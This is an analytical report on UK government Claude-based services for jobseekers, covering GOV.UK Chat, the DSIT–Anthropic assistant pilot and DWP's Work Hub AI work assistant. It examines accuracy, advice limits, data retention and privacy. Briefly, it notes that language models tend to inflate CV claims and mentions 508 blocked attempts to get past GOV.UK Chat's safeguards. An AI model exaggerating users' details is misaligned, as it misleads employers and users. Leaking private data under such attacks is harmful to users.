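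The group thought accuracy in its test was below 90%, though it gave no figure and said its sample was small and covered only tax. The pension question is particularly relevant to the jobseeker assistant. GDS had designed the chatbot to ask for clarification when a question was ambiguous, but this question was clear and left out a fact that the person did not know was important. A human adviser would probably have asked about other income before answering.

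### From guidance to advice

Unlike the jobseeker assistant, GOV.UK Chat does not attempt to give advice, but the difference is less clear in practice. One of the example questions in DSIT's launch press release is "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?" Guidance can answer the first half, but the second half requires applying the rules to the user's circumstances. GOV.UK Chat leaves this to the user and links to tools such as a benefits checker.

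The jobseeker assistant would have to apply the rules itself. It could read the guidance correctly and still be wrong about the person's circumstances, as GOV.UK Chat was when it treated a pension as someone's whole income. To avoid this, it would need to ask the right questions before answering. GDS's published results do not show how well Claude does that.

Much career advice also has no official page to check it against. GDS's content designers can use official guidance to write an ideal answer on whether a bookkeeping course is free to someone on Universal Credit, then score the chatbot against it. But guidance doesn't cover whether the warehouse worker in Leeds would be any good at bookkeeping, and two experienced careers advisers might disagree. Evaluators would have to ask several advisers to rate each reply, or follow people for long enough to see how the advice turned out. The links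 that let GOV.UK Chat users check an answer would be of little help here either.

Responsibility for the answers would also have to change. According to its transparency record, GDS offers no appeals process because the chatbot only summarises guidance and does not make or assist decisions. That reasoning would be hard to defend for an assistant that had advised someone to stop looking for work and enrol on a course. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tells users of GOV.UK Chat to take screenshots of its answers and warns that taxpayers remain responsible for following the rules.

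### Memory and personal information

GOV.UK Chat already has a simple memory. It groups a person's conversations under their One Login account so they can continue one later, and it uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. Anthropic promised jobseekers a similar feature, according to HTN's *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant to help people navigate GOV.UK* (2026).

*About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official guidance, says that answers will be more accurate if people clear their old messages before changing the subject. If a few old questions about childcare can make an answer about tax less accurate, several months of a jobseeker's history could reduce accuracy much more. The worker in Leeds might recover from the back injury, move in with a partner or start claiming a different benefit, and the assistant would have to detect that its stored information was out of date.

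After someone clears a conversation from their phone, GDS keeps a copy on its servers for 12 months, according to DSIT's privacy notice for the app pilot. People can separately ask GDS to erase their data. If the jobseeker assistant's clear button worked the same way, it would not give jobseekers the "full control" Anthropic promised.

GDS said at the launch that the chatbot filters out any personal information people provide. Its transparency record describes a much narrower filter, which looks for common formats such as phone numbers. A sentence like "I hurt my back and my partner has left me" has no such format, so it would reach the model. GDS accepts that some personal details will get past this filter, and relies on later checks to keep them out of the answers.

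People readily share such details. Readers commenting on GDS's December 2025 blog post about the chatbot asked staff to change a phone number, cancel a visa application and sort out a tax return. Staff had to delete personal information from several comments. Some users in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their details. GOV.UK Chat could not offer that, and it has no access to Universal Credit accounts or other departments' services.

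GOV.UK Chat's failures are less dangerous because it holds so little information about its users. Someone who got past its safeguards would probably produce an embarrassing or harmful piece of text. With an assistant that remembered people's health problems and could contact other services, they might obtain private information or send a request in another person's name. GDS gained useful experience from stopping 508 attempts, but those attempts were against a system that held much less private information.

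### Which results would carry over

GDS's experience of hosting and running Claude would carry over most directly to the jobseeker assistant. GDS could reuse the hosting, the monitoring and much of the search system for answering questions about published rules. The chatbot handled demand comfortably in the pilots, but it received only 15,000 questions in its first seven weeks, about 300 a day, which is far too few to test a national service.

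The findings on trust would probably carry over too, and they would matter more. In the 2023 test, some people dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. GDS then rewrote its warnings, and *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be wrong. Users have since told GDS that the chatbot seems more capable than they expected from government. An assistant that remembered their name and last week's interview would probably seem even more capable, and people might check its advice less often.

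The 90% accuracy figure would not apply to the jobseeker assistant, because GDS measured it on questions that published guidance can answer. The assistant would need its own figure, based on whole conversations in which people forget things, change their minds and leave out the most important fact.

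## June to December 2026: a Claude-based jobs assistant goes live, and what is known of the pilot

The first Claude-based tool for British jobseekers to reach the public came from DWP. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced it on 8 June 2026 in one sentence near the end of a long speech, *Prime Minister’s speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026). He called it "our new AI jobs tool" and said it would help people out of work find the right jobs and create their CVs. He mentioned neither Anthropic nor the assistant DSIT had announced in January.

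The government launched the tool as a three-month DWP trial, offering help with CVs, applications, job searches and career choices. It was part of a package for young people starting work, according to SME Web's *Government announces AI impact support for entry-level jobs* (2026). The package also included an alliance to map how entry-level jobs are changing, starting with the digital sector because it is highly exposed to AI. Including the alliance was an improvement on January, when DSIT and Anthropic offered an AI tool to the unemployed without mentioning AI's own effect on jobs.

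The tool has had several names. SME Web called it a "job centre in your pocket" in a headline, while DWP called it an "AI conversational tool" in July and calls it the AI work assistant on its website.

### Work Hub

The assistant is one of several tools on DWP's Work Hub website. DWP prepared for the site by trialling new ways of working at a jobcentre in Wakefield from April 2025 and testing digital tools from that September, according to the roadmap page *Jobs and careers service*.

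In March 2026 DWP set out what it wanted from the finished service in *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026). People would get support on their phones at any hour, and suggestions for jobs that fitted their skills and schedule. Their "context and story" would carry over from the website to the phone line or the jobcentre, so they would not have to start again. This is close to what Anthropic had promised two months earlier, although DWP did not mention the company.

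Three of the site's designers describe their research in *How user-centred design shaped a new jobs and careers homepage* (2026). They interviewed jobseekers, read more than 120 reports, and sorted people into four groups by how confident they were of finding work and how much they were doing to find it. The "hopeful but passive" group expected a job to turn up and rarely applied. People in the "discouraged but trying" group kept applying with little belief that it would work.

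The designers then tested two homepages. One listed the tools, and the other began with sentences a jobseeker might say, such as "I've applied for so many jobs and I'm not getting anywhere", each leading to the tools most likely to help. The second did much better. This simple routing needs no AI, because the designers decided in advance where each sentence would lead.

The French trial by Crépon and colleagues suggests this is a sensible way to divide people, since encouragement helped pessimistic jobseekers and the researchers thought it might harm optimistic ones. But the researchers compared people's hopes with official records, whereas Work Hub's visitors classify themselves, and someone who is too optimistic is unlikely to know it.

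### How the assistant runs

DWP confirmed the link to Anthropic in one line of its *Work Hub privacy policy*, which a government web archive copied on 8 June. The assistant uses Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock platform, in accounts that DWP controls. GDS runs GOV.UK Chat in much the same way, though Amazon processes that chatbot's data in the EU and Work Hub's in the UK. Amazon may use Work Hub's data only as DWP instructs. DWP does not list Anthropic among the organisations that receive personal information.

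Keeping the data in Britain addresses one concern about foreign suppliers, but Work Hub's assistant still depends on two American companies, Amazon and Anthropic. The Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, has urged lawmakers to reduce the state's "overreliance" on American technology companies, as Quinn reported on the news site DIGIT.

People can sign in with GOV.UK One Login, which passes their email address to DWP. DWP says that everything else it knows about them comes from what they type and how they use the site. So the assistant apparently cannot look up a Universal Credit claim, even though DWP pays the benefit. The warehouse worker in Leeds would have to explain the redundancy, the rented flat and the back injury from the beginning. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the assistant from detecting when someone leaves out an important fact that DWP already holds.

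DWP's *Work Hub terms of use* set the minimum age at 16 and direct younger people to the National Careers Service or Careers Wales. Users do not have to be unemployed or claiming benefits. They can use most of the site without giving personal information, but must provide some to build a CV.

These rules date from the launch. DWP planned to review the terms in October 2026, so it may have changed them since.

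### What the assistant does not cover

DWP says that Work Hub gives "tailored information" about jobs and careers and "does not give advice about benefits or any other subject". The phrase "or any other subject" is strange because, read literally, it also rules out career advice, which the government had advertised.

DWP warns users that AI answers may be false, incomplete, misleading or out of date, and that nobody checks them before they appear. It says it is not responsible for what the service produces, and suggests that users consider specialist advice before relying on the answers. DWP is probably trying to limit its responsibility. A person who asks whether to retrain as a bookkeeper will get an answer that feels like advice, whatever the terms call it.

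In January, neither DSIT nor Anthropic had said who would be responsible for wrong advice from their assistant. For its own tool, DWP lets users report a wrong or harmful answer through a contact form. It says it will reply "if it's appropriate", but does not offer to put right any loss.

Leaving benefits out of the assistant's scope avoids the most dangerous mistakes. If the worker in Leeds asks whether a full-time course would affect their Universal Credit, the assistant should decline to answer and perhaps provide a link. But the worker still needs to know before enrolling, and for many people on low incomes the effect on benefits decides whether they can take a course or a part-time job. A work coach can discuss the course and its effect on benefits in one conversation.

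#### CVs

DWP makes users responsible for their CVs, including the accuracy of the information in them. This matters more when a language model helps with the writing, because models tend to exaggerate what they are given. A model can easily turn "helped train two new starters" into "led staff training", and the user may not notice the change or may like it. The user then has to explain the claim if an employer asks about it at the interview.

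Work Hub's own CV builder may not use a language model, since DWP mentions Claude only in connection with the assistant. DWP said in July that people enter their experience, qualifications, skills and strengths and the tool turns them into a CV, which an ordinary form could do. People can also ask a commercial chatbot to write a whole CV. DWP does not discourage jobseekers from using AI, and it planned to start teaching them how in Barnsley from September. The course could cover using AI to tailor CVs and cover letters, and how employers use digital tools, according to *Barnsley residents to get practical AI training to help them find work*.

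### What DWP keeps, and for how long

DWP keeps a person's saved CVs, past searches and favourite jobs for as long as they use Work Hub, and removes inactive accounts after 24 months. Users can delete a CV at any time or close their account, which immediately removes their CVs and personal information.

DWP keeps what it calls anonymised records of conversations for up to 24 months, even if the user closes their account. If the worker in Leeds found a job and closed the account in September 2026, DWP could still have a record in September 2028 of the conversation about the back injury. GDS keeps cleared GOV.UK Chat conversations for half as long.

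These records may not be anonymous. DWP keeps them partly to "help people who report problems with their account", which staff could hardly do without finding the right person's record. Conversations are also hard to anonymise. Even with the worker's name removed, the text might still include the warehouse, the date it closed, the injury and the part of Leeds where they live. If DWP can connect a record to a person, it is still personal data, and the person keeps their legal rights over it.

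DWP relies on "public task" rather than consent as its legal ground for processing personal data, under a 1973 law that lets it run employment services. Its offer to delete CVs immediately therefore probably goes beyond what the law requires.

#### Whether a work coach can see it

People on Universal Credit have the most to lose if DWP uses their conversations for other purposes, because they might tell the assistant about occasional cash work or admit that they applied for no jobs all week. DWP says of the conversation and account records, "We do not use it for benefit claims." It also says in the terms that only an employer the user applies to will see their personal information.

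But elsewhere in the privacy policy, DWP says it may use people's information "for any of our purposes", and paying benefits is one of its main purposes. The specific promise presumably overrides this general statement, but DWP should make that clear to worried claimants.

DWP's longer-term plans are harder to reconcile with the promise. In March it wrote that the new service would let it see what Universal Credit claimants had done and how they were meeting the commitments agreed with their work coach. DWP would have to change Work Hub's terms before linking the site to claims in that way, and it has pledged to tell users about any big change and ask them to agree again. Work Hub might then be optional in theory, but claimants who did not use it would have less to show their work coach.

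### The January promises and the June product

The table compares what DSIT and Anthropic promised in January with what DWP offered on Work Hub at the launch.

| January promise | Who made it | Work Hub in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Career advice | DSIT and Anthropic | Tailored information, which DWP says is not advice |
| Access to training | Anthropic | Information about training; no mention of checking funding or enrolling anyone |
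| Explanations of support | Anthropic | Links to other support; no advice on benefits |
| Routing to the right service | Anthropic | A homepage that leads people to suitable tools; no mention of referrals |
| Memory between visits | Anthropic | Saved CVs, searches and jobs; unclear whether the assistant uses past conversations |
| Control over data | Anthropic | Users can delete CVs and accounts, but DWP keeps conversation records for up to 24 months |
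| Optional use | DSIT and Anthropic | "You can choose whether you use this service" |

Work Hub meets the promise of optional use and comes fairly close on career advice, but falls well short on explaining support. It is hard to tell whether it has the promised memory. DWP says it uses people's information to personalise guidance, which could include earlier conversations, but it lists only CVs, searches and favourite jobs as things people can return to. If the assistant doesn't retain earlier conversations, people would have to repeat much of their story even with a saved CV.

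DWP offered more than DSIT and Anthropic had described in one respect, by including real vacancies in Work Hub and letting people apply through the site. The site sends the employer the applicant's name, email address, CV and any cover letter. This fills one of the largest gaps in the January plan, although DWP has not said whether the assistant can search the vacancies itself or only suggests that the user search them.

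There is also little sign that the assistant is agentic. In July, DWP described it as helping people to identify their skills and the steps they could take to find a job or progress at work (departments' text, reprinted in CDI's *DfE and DWP launch joint careers policy and delivery newsletter*, 2026). A separate tool turns goals into an action plan. A chatbot with good instructions could do what DWP describes without using other services.

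### Is it the same project?

The AI work assistant is probably a separate DWP project, but neither DWP, DSIT nor Anthropic seems to have said so.

That both assistants use Claude is weak evidence of a link between them, because any department with an Amazon account can rent the model through Bedrock without an agreement with Anthropic or help from its engineers. People might also infer a link because both assistants are for jobseekers and DWP's opened in the year DSIT had chosen for its pilot.

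The evidence that these are two separate projects is stronger. DWP runs Work Hub and decides how to use its data, whereas DSIT had asked for a partner to work with GDS. In the terms, DWP names two "trusted partners" that may build or support its tools: Amazon, and DeskPro, whose software DWP uses to answer users' messages. If Anthropic's engineers had spent months building the assistant, DWP would have had good reason to list the company too. The homepage's designers do thank GDS's GOV.UK team, but only for branding and illustrations.

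The dates also suggest that DWP's digital tools and DSIT's assistant had separate origins. DWP started testing its tools in September 2025, the month bidding for DSIT's tender closed and before the contract was due to begin. On 23 February 2026, four weeks after the January announcement, the DWP minister Diana Johnson answered a question about partnerships with companies and the use of AI in the new jobs service. She said the service would use "the right technology, including AI", and that the department was considering a wide range of ways to deliver it (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Schemes*, 2026). She did not mention DSIT or Anthropic, although the question gave her an obvious opportunity to do so if DSIT's assistant was going to be part of that service.

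GDS might still have passed its prototype, or what it learned from it, to DWP in the spring. That would explain why DWP had an assistant ready in June and why so little has come out about the GOV.UK one. This is speculation, though. An official transparency record for the AI work assistant, like the one GDS published for GOV.UK Chat, would probably show whether the two projects are connected, but none appears to be public.

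### The trial's results

A three-month trial that began on 8 June would have ended in early September. As of early December, DWP does not seem to have published any results or user numbers, or said whether it had extended the trial.

Work Hub itself stayed open. In October a Conservative peer, Baroness Stedman-Scott, asked what it did that jobcentres did not already do. The minister Baroness Sherlock replied on 26 October that it was open to all working-age adults and to employers, while jobcentres mainly serve people on benefits. UK Parliament's *Employment Schemes* (2026) records her saying that people can use it to search for jobs, build a CV, create action plans and get employment support online. She did not mention an AI assistant. The omission may mean nothing, because "employment support" could include the assistant, but it is surprising given that a prime minister had announced the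 tool in June.

In March DWP had promised to "test first, measure what matters, stop what doesn’t work, and scale what does", and to share what it learned about "AI powered conversations". DWP could fairly easily count users and ask whether they liked the assistant, but it would be harder to find out whether it helped them get jobs. By July the tools were open to everyone, so there was no obvious comparison group. DWP also collects little data that would let it match Work Hub users to employment records, unless it asks some of them to take part in a study. It could instead promote the assistant heavily in some areas and not in others, then compare how many people found work, much as the researchers did with individual jobseekers for the French website Bob Emploi.

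### The combined jobs and careers service

DWP's combined service opened in England in October 2026, as planned, at least in its basic form, with Work Hub as its website. The careers advisers moved into DWP on 1 October, ending 14 years of outsourcing.

DWP has not finished building it. *Get Britain Working* (2026), the policy paper DWP published on 2 July, also covers changes for the rest of this Parliament. According to CDI's *DWP update on the Jobs and Careers Service*, these include a larger digital service, more personalised support, and closer integration of careers advice with jobcentres.

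The CIPD, the human resources professional body, was concerned about jobseekers who need face-to-face help. DWP's answer has changed. In 2025 it said people not on benefits would be "served digitally, through a self-service option", according to FE Week's *Careers advisers promised DWP transition plan within six months*. By July 2026 it wanted qualified advisers to concentrate on people with greater barriers to work or learning, including disabled people and young people outside education and work, whether or not they claimed benefits. In October a spokesperson told Mellor that the department would help "everyone" who wanted careers advice.

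DWP may find that hard to do with the staff it has. The contractors had employed an estimated 1,000 people, and DWP offered jobs to about 800, but it plans to serve as many customers as before. If each adviser has more people to see, DWP will be tempted to send the easier cases to Work Hub. That might work well for a confident office worker who wants a better CV, but it would be a poor result for someone who only appears confident on a form.

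Since 1 October, people can also no longer reach a human at the old careers service by online chat, email, post or requested callback, according to the National Careers Service. Those who want to type their questions, perhaps because they are deaf or anxious on the telephone, can try the AI work assistant if it is still running, but no adviser checks its answers first.

The Barnsley course offers help in person, but only to people who already use technology comfortably in everyday life. People who don't are the most likely to struggle with Work Hub.

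### The DSIT and Anthropic pilot by December 2026

Much less is known about the assistant DSIT and Anthropic announced. By early December, neither the government nor Anthropic appears to have announced the start of a public trial, the number of users, any results, a delay or a cancellation. DSIT had expected the pilot to begin before the end of 2026.

The most informative statement on the pilot is still the one Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, made to Parliament on 16 March. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that GDS was carrying out the pilot, that it "will be concluding soon", and that the government would then evaluate "the concept" to decide how to develop it. This is puzzling because DSIT had said seven weeks earlier that the pilot was still to come.

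Murray probably meant the work of building and studying a prototype. If the contract began on the date in the tender, DSIT's six-month minimum for a prototype ended about two weeks after his answer. The word "concept" also fits something that few people outside government had used. On this reading, the public trial was a later step that would go ahead only if the evaluation was good enough.

Murray was probably thinking of the agentic assistant, because he spoke of helping people through "complex life events", which was its purpose. He might have meant GOV.UK Chat, which also uses Claude and opened to the public ten days later, but GDS is unlikely to have been evaluating the "concept" of a chatbot it was about to release. GDS may also have already tried the assistant with a small group of jobseekers without announcing it, in which case the pilot happened earlier than planned and the public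 has not seen the results.

In mid-March, two days after Murray's answer, Narayan told MPs that Anthropic "are developing" the assistant, according to Parallel Parliament. No later ministerial statement on the assistant's progress appears to be public.

The contract may have ended since then. Under the tender it was to run until 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027. The government has not said whether DSIT or its successor extended it. If it was extended, Anthropic's engineers could still be working with GDS. If not, their part of the project finished two months ago, and the government has not said whether GDS has the means to continue alone or is left with a prototype that nobody is developing.

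#### Who is responsible now

The change of prime minister in July made the question harder to answer, because the new government broke up DSIT without saying which department had taken over the assistant. GDS staff are the most likely to have kept the work, since they were doing it in March.

DWP's leadership changed less over the summer, and most of the people who wanted Work Hub were still there to defend it. Pat McFadden remained secretary of state, although the department got a new permanent secretary, its most senior official. Andrew Western, the minister in charge of DWP's transformation in March, was employment minister by October.

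Officials had also come to favour fewer, larger projects over small, separate ones. In June, GDS's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reported on a year of AI trials across government. It found that departments could run pilots well enough, but that expanding them was slow and several departments were often doing similar work at the same time. GDS gave AI tutoring in schools and the analysis of NHS scans as examples of the larger projects it wanted. The report did not mention the jobseeker assistant.

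Two Claude-based assistants for jobseekers, in two departments, closely resemble the duplication GDS complained about. If the government kept only one, DWP's would be the natural choice, because it is already public and connected to vacancies. GDS could use its work for another life moment, such as moving home. This is only a guess based on what would be sensible, and the silence since March is no stronger evidence for it than for an ordinary delay.

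The Liverpool project for young jobseekers, agreed in November 2026, adds another set of AI tools for people looking for work. Trained advisers will still make the decisions in that project, whereas on Work Hub the jobseeker is the first person to read what the assistant writes.
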